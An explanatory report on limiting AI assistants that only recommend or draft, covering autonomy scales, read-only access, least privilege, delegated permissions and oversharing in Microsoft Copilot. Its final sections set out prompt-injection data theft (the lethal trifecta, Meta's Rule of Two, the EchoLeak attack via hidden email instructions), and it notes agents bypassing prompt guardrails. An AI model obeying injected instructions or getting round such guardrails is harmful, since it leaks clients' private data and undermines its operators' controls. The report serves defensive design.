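# Read-only access, human review and structured logging for AI assistants that only recommend or draft

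## Assistants that only recommend or draft, and the controls placed on them

A low-autonomy assistant is an AI system that retrieves, recommends or drafts, and leaves any action outside the system to a person. It may summarise a contract, find the rule in a staff handbook that answers a question, suggest the cause of a software fault or write the first version of a letter. It does not send the letter, change the software or update a customer's record. A person reads its output and decides what to do with it. Many AI systems in offices are of this kind, and organisations usually place four controls on them: limits on the data they can reach, tests of their output, human sign-off before any consequential action, and a log of inputs and outputs.

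### How such an assistant works

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists three parts for a simple application: a model, instructions and, in some cases, memory. The model is a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue an input with likely words. Memory carries information from earlier sessions into later ones, which is convenient, but sensitive details may remain stored after the task they were needed for.

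Suppose a bank employee asks for a summary of a client's income. Her request is the prompt. The software around the model combines it with standing instructions that the organisation wrote, for example to use only the supplied documents and to cite them. In the next step, called retrieval, the software searches the documents and records it has permission to read and copies the best-matching passages into the model's input. The model generates text from that whole input, and the software shows the result as a draft, which the employee then corrects, discards or uses. Only the software reads the databases in this sequence, and the organisation sets its permissions, so the organisation can limit what it retrieves without relying on the model to follow those limits.

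A language model produces likely text, which can be false. A summary may contain an income figure that does not appear in any document, or cite a document that does not exist. Engineers call such errors hallucinations, and they usually read as smoothly as the true sentences around them.

Prompt injection is text in a document or message that the model treats as an instruction. The model receives the client's documents and the employee's request in the same input, so an instruction to leave out a lawsuit, hidden in an uploaded file, may change the draft.

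IMDA counts both, along with bias and data leakage, among the risks that more active AI systems inherit from their language models. Removing an assistant's ability to act therefore does not remove these risks, but the harm can then come from someone believing what the assistant writes rather than from an action it takes.

### Autonomy, authority and capability

Autonomy is how far a system decides its own steps. Authority is what its tools and permissions let it do. People often run the two together, and IMDA separates them with a software-engineering agent in several configurations (an agent, here, is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal). In one configuration the agent may search and read any file to diagnose a problem but cannot write to any of them, so it has a good deal of autonomy and little authority. In another it may browse the web and modify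 files, but only with human approval at each step or along a fixed procedure, which gives it wide authority and little autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a more extreme case: an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs in the background of an application without supervision, has high autonomy and can do almost nothing. (Their nearest term for authority is "agency".)

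Capability is what a system could do if its owner allowed it. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from the agent's capability. A system that scores well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a copilot that ExxonMobil built for its oil and gas field engineers, who review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. A supervising program sends each question to a specialised sub-agent for querying databases, searching operating procedures, reading engineering drawings or doing the physics of equipment sizing. The paper rates capability from C1 to C5 and permitted autonomy separately from A1 to A5. The copilot rates C3, meaning that it can reason, plan, call tools and complete tasks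 that people define. On capability alone, ExxonMobil could have let it act under supervision (A3), but the company deployed it at A2, where it gives advice and people perform every consequential action.

The reasons were specific to the work. Engineers have no external ground truth to check the copilot's conclusions against, nobody can undo a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is down the well, and reading the evidence correctly often takes tacit engineering judgement. At A2, a failure is a flawed recommendation, which a reviewer has a chance to catch. The company's account of its own system shows that an organisation can keep a capable system at low authority in production, but the paper gives no figures on how often the engineers catch flawed recommendations.

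The same group describes a still more capable system, rated C4, that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It runs at A3, with a person approving the important repairs. The company could also run it at A2, where it would recommend repairs and staff would carry them out. It could switch the system between the two settings without reassessing its capability.

The copilot writes and runs its own database queries, but ExxonMobil did not let it act on physical or production systems. The phrase "low-autonomy assistant" is therefore a little loose. Its definition is based on outside effects, which are mostly a matter of authority rather than autonomy, so an assistant can choose its own searches and still meet it.

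### How current schemes mark the lowest levels

Ranking machines by how much they leave to people comes from human-factors engineering. In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea machines, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT set out a ten-level scale, from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it without consulting anyone. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension by splitting a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. An assistant that drafts memos is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, somewhat automated in choosing an action, and not automated in carrying it out. Zheng and colleagues still refer readers to the 1978 report for help in refining their own levels.

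Five recent schemes apply the idea to systems built on language models, and they draw the bottom of the scale in different places.

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At Level 1, the operator does the planning and asks the AI for help, as with copilots in office software and code editors. The assistant may also propose an action and carry it out once the user approves.

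*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) bases its levels of AI autonomy on the six levels of driving automation that car makers and regulators use. At Level 0, the AI provides information, analysis or recommendations, and humans perform all actions. At Level 1, the AI carries out actions, but only after a person has approved each one. Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offered the scheme to start a discussion, and it is not an Alliance standard.

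The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) classed its two lowest levels of agent as read-only. An "observe" agent reads from defined data sources and shows its output only to the user who asked. It is typically used to summarise documents, retrieve information and explain code. An "advise" agent writes recommendations, drafts (such as emails or reports) or proposed actions. Humans review all of its output and carry out the actions by hand.

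IMDA adapts the roles from Feng and colleagues. In its lowest autonomy setting, "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action of the agent. IMDA treats the difference between reading and writing separately, under authority.

In the ExxonMobil paper, level A1 covers tools that perform one bounded task each time a person calls them, such as a pattern-recognition model. Tools that give advice are one level higher, at A2. Zheng and colleagues separate the two levels because a mistake at A1 stays within a single call and the caller can correct it, whereas advice can indirectly make human decisions worse.

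The table shows how the schemes differ by applying each one's definitions to an email assistant that can only draft, and then to the same assistant with a button that makes it send the email.

| Scheme | Drafts an email, cannot send it | Drafts an email and sends it once the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1, user as operator | Level 1, user as operator |
| Reavis | Level 0 | Level 1 |
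| Gartner | Level 2, advise | Level 3, act with approval |
| IMDA | Agent proposes, human operates; read-only | Agent proposes, human operates; can write |
| Zheng and colleagues | A2 | A3 |

"Level 1" therefore means little unless the scale is named, because Gartner uses it for a lookup tool that cannot draft and Reavis uses it for a system that can send mail. Feng and colleagues base their levels on who is in charge of the work, so giving an assistant permission to send does not change its level. It does change the level for Gartner, Reavis and the ExxonMobil group, who base theirs on who executes the action. Their criterion is more useful for choosing controls, because an assistant with permission to send is safe only as long as its approval step works. Without that permission, it cannot send anything even if the approval step fails or it receives an injected instruction.

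The schemes also differ on whether drafting should have its own level. Reavis places everything that only informs at Level 0 and calls the risk there minimal because the AI cannot act. Gartner separates drafting from lookup because a draft can anchor its reader's judgement through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. How much control an assistant needs as a result is disputed, but the distinction itself is sound, because people often notice when they are given the wrong document but have to look for the faults in a finished memo.

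An autonomy level applies to a particular configuration of a product rather than to the product as a whole. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the operator-to-observer scale to 30 widely used agents and found that autonomy could vary widely within a single agent, with ordinary chat at Level 1 and a "deep research" mode anywhere from Level 3 to Level 5. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites through the same interface, so users may not foresee which requests will have real-world effects. An organisation that approves a chatbot therefore has to establish which modes it has approved. Checking afterwards is even harder, and Reavis leaves open what evidence would show an auditor that a system operates at its claimed level.

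### The missing NIST overlay

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project to write AI overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adjusted to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five use cases and lists "Assistant/Large Language Model" separately from single-agent and multi-agent systems. The purpose statements in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* draw the same distinction as the schemes above: generative AI creates new content in response to a user's prompt, while agent systems can make decisions and act with limited human supervision.

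NIST has not published the assistant overlay. When the project page was last updated, on 20 October 2026, its only overlay text was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies from historical data. NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and is taking the use cases one at a time. The overlays will be voluntary, and their AI-specific controls will add to ordinary security. In the January outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already runs the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems.

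These pages use "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST renamed the project in October but left its earlier documents unchanged. The new name does not indicate how powerful a system is, since NIST also uses it for chat assistants. OCC (2026), from the US regulator of national banks, uses the same term in a framework for bank examiners, which has sections on human-in-the-loop controls and risk tiers.

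### A bank's drafting assistant

Bank of Singapore, the private-banking arm of the Singaporean group OCBC, uses an assistant that drafts source-of-wealth memos. These memos explain, with evidence, how a wealthy client acquired their money, which a private bank must establish to guard against money laundering and terrorism financing. Relationship managers, who deal with clients, used to write the memos by hand from hundreds of pages. The tool went into use in June 2025, according to OCBC's *Private Banking*.

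In the process that Bank of Singapore (2025) describes, the relationship manager gathers and uploads the client's documents, such as financial statements, tax notices, property valuations, company filings and payslips. The tool reviews them and generates a report in a standard structure. It also checks whether the client's claims are plausible by comparing them with salary and company revenue benchmarks from the databases of the bank and its parent. The manager reviews and refines the draft, then submits it to internal review teams, who assess it as part of the bank's controls on money laundering. All processing takes place on a private cloud that only the bank uses.

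IMDA presents the system as a case study in limiting autonomy by design, and names three limits:

- The agents perform narrow tasks (extracting, drafting, checking) and never a whole decision.
- They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them.
- They have no authority to decide. People review the work at critical points, one of which comes after the system has assessed the income and financial documents, and the final validation and approval belong to designated reviewers.

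The system makes no credit, onboarding or risk decisions on its own. It is an "advise" agent in Gartner's terms and Level 0 in Reavis's, although the bank markets it as agentic AI.

OCBC's own publicity is harder to reconcile with the limit on starting work. OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* says the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks", identifies gaps in the data and prompts follow-ups. The two accounts are compatible if the workflow starts the job and the agent then chooses the order of the steps, which is probably what OCBC means, but neither account confirms this. OCBC also writes that the agent keeps refining its behaviour from past inputs. If so, the results of a test in January may no longer apply in June. The sources agree on the central fact that relationship managers and compliance staff keep the judgement and the final approval.

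A newer OCBC platform, HELIOS, also produces source-of-wealth reports. OCBC (2026) announced it in July 2026 as a way to complete much of the background checking before a relationship manager approaches a prospective client. Collecting information about people who are not yet clients is a wider task than summarising documents a manager has uploaded. The three limits IMDA published two months earlier describe the drafting system, not HELIOS.

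The bank reports that writing a memo now takes one hour instead of ten days, not counting the internal review that follows. Because managers now review and refine a finished draft instead of spending days with the documents, they may know the documents less well and mainly through the draft.

Bank of Singapore describes the gain in accuracy as substantial but gives no number for it, so the following example uses invented inputs. A hypothetical bank produces 1,000 memos a month, and 5% of the drafts contain a material error, meaning a false, unsupported or missing statement that could change what the reader decides. Reviewers catch 60% of these flawed drafts. Each month, they therefore receive 50 flawed drafts, stop 30 and pass 20.

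### The four controls

The published guidance converges on much the same controls for a system like this. For its "observe" level Gartner recommends scoped access to data, user authentication, usage logging, and basic functional and security testing. For "advise" it adds tests for accuracy and hallucination, evaluations specific to the domain, and training for users in how far to rely on the output; human review is already part of that level's definition. IMDA lists access controls, guardrails (automatic checks on what a system takes in and does), human approvals and logging among the standard components of an agent. Put in terms of the memo, the controls and the harms they are meant to prevent are these:

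- Read-only access lets the assistant fetch data from the bank's systems but not change it, and least privilege narrows the fetching to what the memo needs, to prevent altered records and to reduce leakage, which is information reaching someone who is not entitled to it through the assistant's output or requests.
- Before release and after every significant change, testers run the assistant on cases with known answers and on hostile documents, to find material errors and leaks before a relationship manager has to rely on the drafts.
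- Sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person with the authority, knowledge and time to refuse, and it comes before any consequential step (one that is hard to reverse, creates liability or significantly affects a person), to prevent a wrong memo from turning into a wrong decision about a client.
- A structured log records each request, its sources, the output and the human decision in fixed, machine-readable fields, to prevent a mistake or a leak from going unnoticed or becoming impossible to trace.

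## What read-only access restricts and how it is enforced

An account with read-only access to a client database can look up records, but the database rejects any attempt by that account to add, edit or delete them. The distinction between reading and writing does not cover sending well. An email that quotes a client's income does not change the database, but nobody can take the information back once it is sent.

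The term "read-only" also doesn't specify which systems the assistant may read, which records and fields inside them, on whose behalf, or for how long. One assistant at a bank might have read-only access to a single client's payslips for an afternoon, and another to every client's transactions indefinitely. The usual principle for setting these limits is least privilege, which means no more access than the task needs. IMDA applies it to time as well as data. It says that permissions should normally lapse after a session or a set period, that the agent should not be able to pass them on, and that there should be an explicit way to request more.

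An assistant can have one of these restrictions without the other. IMDA published a case study of Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a credential that names the employee records the agent may use and caps the bank transfer. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside protected hardware, and the agent works with reference numbers that do not reveal them. The agent moves money, so its access is not read-only, but it sees less sensitive data than an assistant that summarises payslips.

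### Where a limit can sit

Suppose a bank wants to make sure its memo assistant never deletes a client record. It could prohibit deletion in the prompt, leave deletion out of the assistant's tools, give the assistant a credential that cannot delete records, or restrict the data store itself.

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest way to enforce read-only access, but also the weakest, because it works only while the model follows it. A model can misread the instruction, lose track of it in a long input or obey a conflicting one hidden in a document. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" guardrails in the prompt.

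A tool is a function that the model can call through the surrounding software, such as one that looks up a client. If the list contains no tool for deleting, the software has nothing to run when the model attempts a deletion. This restriction can fail if a tool does more than its listing suggests. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, includes an example tool that runs any query it receives in SQL, the usual language for databases. SQL can delete tables as well as look up names, so a list containing only this tool may still permit everything.

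A credential is the key, token or account that the software uses to identify itself to another system. If the bank's administrators give the assistant a read-only database account, the model can still write a deletion command and the software can still pass it on, but the database rejects it.

The data store can limit the assistant's access to particular rows and columns. The bank can also give the assistant a separate copy of the data that holds only what it needs, so no request can fetch anything outside that copy. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in another of IMDA's case studies, did this for an agent that answers questions from the public, while its internal agents use company-wide information. Other AI agents choose what goes into the copy, so a mistake by one of them could still give the public agent access to a trade secret.

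Limits enforced by credentials and data stores still hold when the model errs because they don't depend on how the model interpreted the request. The database checks the account and the operation against a table of rights, so the result is the same whether the user wanted the deletion, the model misread her request or an injected instruction triggered it. IMDA therefore prefers deterministic limits, which use fixed logic and give the same result every time, to instructions in a prompt. Where a limit is less reliable than a deterministic one, it recommends more monitoring or human review. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a model may be the better judge. That exception does not apply here because access to a table of client records is easy to put in a rule.

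A deterministic limit can also fail every time if it is set up incorrectly. For example, if an administrator grants write access by mistake, the database will allow every write request. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to see whether they fail.

### The read-only label in the Model Context Protocol

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called a server offers tools, and the assistant's software calls them for the model. The server can attach annotations to each tool, such as `readOnlyHint`, which marks the tool as one that does not modify its environment. This annotation is only a description by whoever wrote the server, and the protocol does not check it, though an administrator could easily mistake it for a restriction. In a March 2026 post on the MCP blog, the maintainers point out that a server can be labelled read-only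 and still delete files. The specification requires the assistant's software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Software most often uses a tool's label to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, so a false label can lead it to skip this step for a tool that needs it. The cautious defaults treat a tool without annotations as able to write, destroy data and reach outside systems. However, many servers ship without annotations, and products differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

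When the maintainers first reviewed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how anyone could use a flag they could not trust. The maintainers now think that a company running its own servers can use annotations to guide policy, but that anything needing a guarantee should be handled by network controls, isolated environments or the authorisation layer. The specification offers a sounder mechanism by allowing a server to list only the tools that each caller's credential permits. GitHub, the code-hosting service, offers a read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on.

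### Whose permissions the assistant uses

When the memo assistant requests a file, the document store can apply the rights of a shared service account or those of the individual user. A shared service account, which the assistant uses for everybody, is simple to set up but needs access to everything that any user might request. With delegated permissions, the assistant presents proof that it is acting for a particular user and can reach only what that user may reach.

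Suppose the hypothetical bank has 20,000 clients and each relationship manager looks after 80. The assistant can read all 20,000 client files if it runs through a shared service account, whichever manager is using it, but only that manager's 80 if it runs with delegated permissions. A memo concerns one client, so least privilege calls for an even narrower rule that lets the assistant read a file only if the manager may read it and it belongs to the open case.

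A shared account creates a risk of the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a more privileged program to do what they could not do themselves. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident with a compiler that had permission to write in its own system directory, where the billing file was also stored. A user told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the billing records. A relationship manager could misuse the memo assistant similarly, perhaps without meaning to, by asking about a colleague's client. The store would receive the request from the service account, which has access to the file, and release it. Only the assistant's own software could prevent this, by checking the manager's rights before passing on each request.

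IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. It acknowledges that current authentication systems struggle when one agent acts for several people with different permissions. Delegation also does not suit every source. A service account that can access only the salary benchmarks is reasonable, because the benchmarks are the same for all managers and an overnight job has no user to act for. Delegation also does not stop a hidden instruction in a file from causing the agent to misuse the manager's own rights, so data can still leak through permitted reads.

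### The Apache Airflow proposal

A draft specification for Apache Airflow, an open-source program that companies use to schedule and run data pipelines, combines these choices. An engineer looking into a failed run currently has to move between logs, configuration and documentation. Shahar Epstein (2026), an Airflow maintainer, proposes an assistant that answers questions about such failures from live data but cannot start, retry or change anything. The proposal, AIP-101, was still a draft in August 2026, with no vote recorded.

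The fullest text is version 45, in which Epstein (2026) treats the model as untrusted and gives every decision about access to the assistant's backend, the ordinary software on the server. The process for a question that needs live data runs roughly as follows:

1. The backend identifies the logged-in user and checks that she has a special permission to use the assistant at all.
2. The model may suggest a lookup, such as the recent runs of one pipeline. The backend treats the suggestion as a hint.
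3. The backend checks that the tool is on a list of approved read-only tools, that the user may see the pipeline, and that the request stays within limits on rate and scope.
4. It passes the user's identity to the service that fetches the data, for example in a signed, short-lived token, so that this service can apply her rights too. The service must not use one shared privileged identity for all users.
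5. The backend removes secrets from the result before the text reaches the model, the screen or the log.

The model cannot influence the checks that follow step 2. If it suggests the wrong lookup in that step, the worst outcome is an irrelevant answer from data the user could already see, provided the checks work.

The current text is much shorter. Epstein keeps the guarantees that the assistant is read-only, never exceeds the user's permissions and sends out nothing sensitive, but he has moved the design into *AIP-101 Appendix*, which he labels non-binding. The current proposal requires Airflow's existing permission system to enforce all access, which leaves more room for interpretation than version 45's outright ban on a shared identity.

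In April 2026 Viquar Khan compared the companion proposal, for the MCP server that would fetch the data, with Airflow's code. In a message that Kaxil (2026) quotes in a reply on the project's mailing list, Khan praises the plan to leave all permission decisions to Airflow because this avoids the confused deputy problem. But he also found that Airflow masks known secrets only when it writes a log, not when someone reads it. If a program printed a password before Airflow had registered it as a secret, the password stays in the log, and Airflow will show it to anyone allowed to read that log. An engineer could always have found the password there, but the assistant would also copy it into the input of a model that an outside company may run. Kaxil is worried about maintenance, because the project already has a backlog of code to review and the new server would add a security boundary that somebody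 has to look after.

### Oversharing

Delegated permissions are only as restrictive as the user's own. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, uses them, and Microsoft states that it shows only organisational data that the user has permission to view. The index that Copilot searches has the same limit, according to Microsoft training material.

This deals with the confused deputy but not with oversharing, where employees have access to more than their jobs require. Microsoft counts oversharing among the most common risks organisations meet when they deploy Copilot. Its *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a site with sensitive personnel documents that someone shared with the whole organisation. The site could go unnoticed while people had to navigate to it by hand, but Copilot brings up its contents when anyone asks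 a matching question, even though nobody's permissions have changed.

Minasyan (2025) writes in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* that most oversharing comes from configuration rather than bad intent. Common causes are sites open to everyone in the organisation, sharing options that default to everyone, and folders whose permissions no longer match their site's.

The available figures come from companies that sell tools for managing such data. Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* reports that close to 60% of the records organisations shared with all their staff contained sensitive information, and that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation. Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale* dates the three million figure to the first half of 2025 and also reports about 3,000 user interactions per organisation.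 That is about 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, far more than anyone reads in an answer. The three million figure therefore probably measures how many records Copilot searched, and gives little idea of how many reached people who should not have seen them.

The software company ShareGate asked more than 850 IT and security leaders in the US, Canada and Europe more directly about harm, and 29% reported that AI had exposed data at their organisation, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms*. While 93% were confident in their governance of Microsoft 365, only 51% had completed an organisation-wide review after turning the AI tools on. The 29% could be too low, because an organisation that has not reviewed its permissions may not know what its assistant has shown to whom. The figure also comes from a vendor, and respondents may have counted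 trivial cases.

The lasting remedy is to correct the permissions, which takes time. Minasyan describes two quicker measures for SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. Restricted Access Control overrides a site's permissions with a strict list of users. Restricted Content Discovery hides the site from Copilot and search but leaves its permissions unchanged, so an employee with the link can still open a file. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced changes to keep content from hidden sites out of Copilot and search results, which suggests that the earlier version let some of it through. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, hiding content also makes search and Copilot results inaccurate or incomplete, because they have less to draw on.

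### Hard cases

Some operations are read-only for one system and not for another.

Saving a draft requires write access, so the memo assistant may have read-only access to every client record and still need permission to create files in a drafts folder. That permission is harmless if the assistant can only add new drafts, but less so if it can overwrite a colleague's memo or if saving a file there automatically emails it to the compliance team. Copying data raises a similar problem. IMDA's framework includes an example command from CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, that backs up a database. The explanation shown to the user calls the command "a read-only operation", and it does leave the database unchanged. But it logs in with the database's most powerful account and writes a complete copy of the data to a backup folder, where different people may have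 access to it.

A web search changes nothing on the sites it finds, but it sends words to an outside server, so a bank should treat it as sending data when setting the assistant's access. If the memo assistant searches for a client's name together with "divorce settlement", the search company learns something about the client. Copilot Chat sends web queries to the Bing search service, which, according to Microsoft, operates separately from Microsoft 365 and handles data under different terms. MCP has one annotation for read-only tools and another for tools that reach outside systems, so a tool correctly labeled read-only can still send data out. By default, CodeBuddy lets its agent read files without approval but requires it to ask before making a network request.

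An assistant with persistent memory writes to its own store. This doesn't change any client record, but the stored information can remain after the user loses permission to read the source. If a manager hands a client over to a colleague on Friday, the database will reject the manager's requests for the file on Monday, but the assistant may still have information from it in memory. Version 45 of the Airflow proposal prohibits sharing conversations between users and reusing privileged data from one interaction in the next.

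A read can also slow or stop a system. IMDA lists overwhelming external systems with requests among the harms that agents cause, and this is a safer guide than its statement that an agent with read-only access to a database cannot affect it. Khan noted that Airflow puts no rate limit on some demanding operations, such as streaming logs, so a model stuck in a loop could use up the web server's connections. In version 45, Epstein responded by requiring timeouts and limits on the size of requests and results, and by recommending rate limits for each user. A bank could also run the assistant's queries against a copy of the database, so that a heavy query slows only the copy.

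"Read-only" is therefore a useful description only when it names the system, as in "read-only on the client database". Anything the assistant may write or send must be listed separately. For instance, the assistant's software must write a log, but the assistant should not be able to alter the log's contents.

### Access rights for the memo assistant

IMDA lists the documents that OCBC's memo system reads, including tax submissions and dividend statements, but does not describe the system's access rights. The table shows what least privilege might look like at the hypothetical bank.

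| Source | What the assistant may read | Whose permissions | For how long | Write or send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents uploaded for the case | All files in this case | Relationship manager's | Until the case closes | No |
| Client database | This client's name, occupation, employer and declared sources of wealth | Relationship manager's | Until the case closes | No |
| Salary and revenue benchmarks | Aggregate figures only | Service account | Standing, with a regular review | No |
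| Memo guidelines and template | Current version | Service account | Standing, with a regular review | No |
| Memos about other clients | Nothing | None | Never | No |
| Reports of suspicious transactions | Nothing | None | Never | No |
| Web search | Nothing | None | Never | No |
| Drafts folder | Drafts for this case | Relationship manager's | Until the case closes | May add a new draft; may not overwrite, submit or send one |

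The assistant follows a template for style and has no access to old memos, which contain other people's financial details. It also has no access to reports of suspicious transactions, because a draft that mentioned one could alert the relationship manager, and through her the client, to an investigation.

When the manager opens a case, the assistant's software obtains a short-lived token that contains her identity and the case number. The document store checks both on every request. Suppose an uploaded letter contains a hidden instruction to fetch the file of another of her clients. Delegated permissions alone would allow this, since she may read both files, but the store rejects the request because the second file belongs to a different case.

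The same rule can make a memo worse. If a client's money came from the sale of her husband's company and the papers are in his file, the assistant cannot see them, and the draft may leave out the main source of her wealth. The manager then has to know the client well enough to notice the gap and request access to the husband's documents for this case, which is slower than giving the assistant access to every file in advance.

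## How a read-only assistant can still leak data

Reavis calls the risk of read-only assistants minimal because they cannot act. The argument assumes that harm comes from changes, such as a deleted record or a wrong payment, that an assistant without write access cannot make changes, and that a person reads whatever it produces before anyone acts on it. If all three assumptions hold, the assistant can do little harm by itself and would need little protection beyond its read-only permissions.

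The premise about write access is mostly sound, as long as the database itself enforces the limit.

A leak can do harm without changing any data. If a client's divorce settlement reaches a newspaper, the client is harmed even though the bank's records are unchanged. Security engineers treat protection from unauthorised change (integrity) and protection from unauthorised disclosure (confidentiality) as separate goals, and read-only access serves only integrity. The assistant still has permission to read files, which is the permission needed to steal them.

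A human reader cannot always prevent a leak, because displaying an answer can itself send data out. When an answer contains an image, the chat window normally requests it from the server named in the image's address, and that address can include confidential text. The request goes out as the answer appears, before anyone has read it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) examines an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could not send emails on its own but could still pass confidential data to an outside server. Even when someone does read the answer first, that person may not be allowed to see the data in it.

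A read-only assistant can do little harm to the records it reads, but it can still disclose them. The harm this can cause depends on what the assistant can read and who receives its output and requests. The recipient may be a colleague without clearance, an outside company that runs part of the service, or an attacker who planted text for the assistant to read.

### Leaks to colleagues

Oversharing and shared service accounts can both expose a file to the wrong employee. A draft can also expose a file's contents to the wrong people, even when all the permissions are correct. Suppose a client uploads her bank statements and accidentally includes some medical bills. The relationship manager is allowed to read everything in the case, so the assistant is too. If the assistant mentions the bills in a draft memo, everyone who later receives the memo learns about her illness. Delegated permissions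 limit which documents the assistant can fetch, but they don't control where the text goes afterwards.

Some organisations add a restriction based on labels. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a data loss prevention rule that keeps Copilot from processing any email marked confidential. Early in 2026 this restriction failed. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the failure to a code error, which let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. However, a sent reply often includes the message it answers, so Copilot presumably had access to some incoming mail too.

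TechRadar dates the discovery to 21 January. According to *Microsoft says Copilot was summarizing confidential emails without permission*, Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and has not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that Microsoft had deployed the fix worldwide by 18 February, when it confirmed the fault. The fault therefore lasted at least two weeks, and about four for customers who received the fix late, but it could have started well before anyone noticed.

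Microsoft says nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the emails were in the users' own mailboxes, and Intelligibberish's description of Copilot summarising protected content for "anyone who asked" probably overstates the exposure. If Microsoft is right, a limit on what Copilot could process failed, but no colleague learned anything new from it directly. The failure still mattered because a summary may not carry the original email's label, so a user could paste it into a shared document without any warning. Administrators who had written the rule correctly also had no reason to suspect that Copilot was ignoring it.

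### Leaks to vendors and other outside services

The model often runs on another company's computers, which receive every passage the software retrieves. Web searches also send data out, and a log may hold another copy of everything. This can all happen without a fault or an attacker, and read-only access does not limit it.

Data leaks when it reaches someone who is not entitled to it. A model provider that processes client files under a contract with the bank is an authorised recipient, but a search service may have no such contract. Permitted material can also contain secrets, such as the unmasked passwords in Airflow's logs.

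The most thorough remedy is to run the model where no outside company can read the data, for example on a private cloud like Bank of Singapore's. A bank that does this has fewer models to choose from and must maintain more of the system itself. A bank that uses an outside provider can still turn off optional services and retrieve less data for each request, but it relies on the provider's software to apply the bank's settings, which Copilot failed to do with confidential emails.

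### The three conditions for theft by an attacker

An outsider has no account at the bank and cannot question the assistant. He can, however, write something that the assistant will later read. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions that together let such a person steal data:

- The assistant has access to private data.
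- It takes in untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control.
- It has some way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

The combination is dangerous because the model may follow an instruction in a document as if the employee had typed it. If any condition is missing, the theft fails because there is no data worth stealing, no attacker able to direct the assistant, or no way to send the data out.

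The memo assistant meets the first two conditions. It reads financial records, and the client or someone else outside the bank wrote most of the documents. Whether it meets the third depends on details a bank could easily overlook. Willison counts loading an image, or even offering a link the user can click, as a way to communicate.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the conditions into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can "change state or communicate externally". An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

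Meta's third property covers both changing state and communicating externally, and read-only access removes only the ability to change state. An organisation that classifies its assistant as read-only could therefore wrongly conclude that the assistant satisfies the rule. Human approval has a similar gap. A person can review an email waiting in a drafts folder, but not an image request that the chat window makes automatically.

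Meta says the rule does not protect against lower-consequence results of injection, such as misinformation in an agent's response. This limit matters more for memos than for Meta's examples. A client who plants an instruction in a tax return to hide a lawsuit from the bank only needs the memo to be false, and that could be worse for the bank than a data leak.

### EchoLeak and ReLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found that an email from outside an organisation could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out the organisation's data. Aim Labs named the weakness EchoLeak. Reports call it a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though she did have to use Copilot. When she asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email along with other material, and the model could follow the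 instructions hidden in the email.

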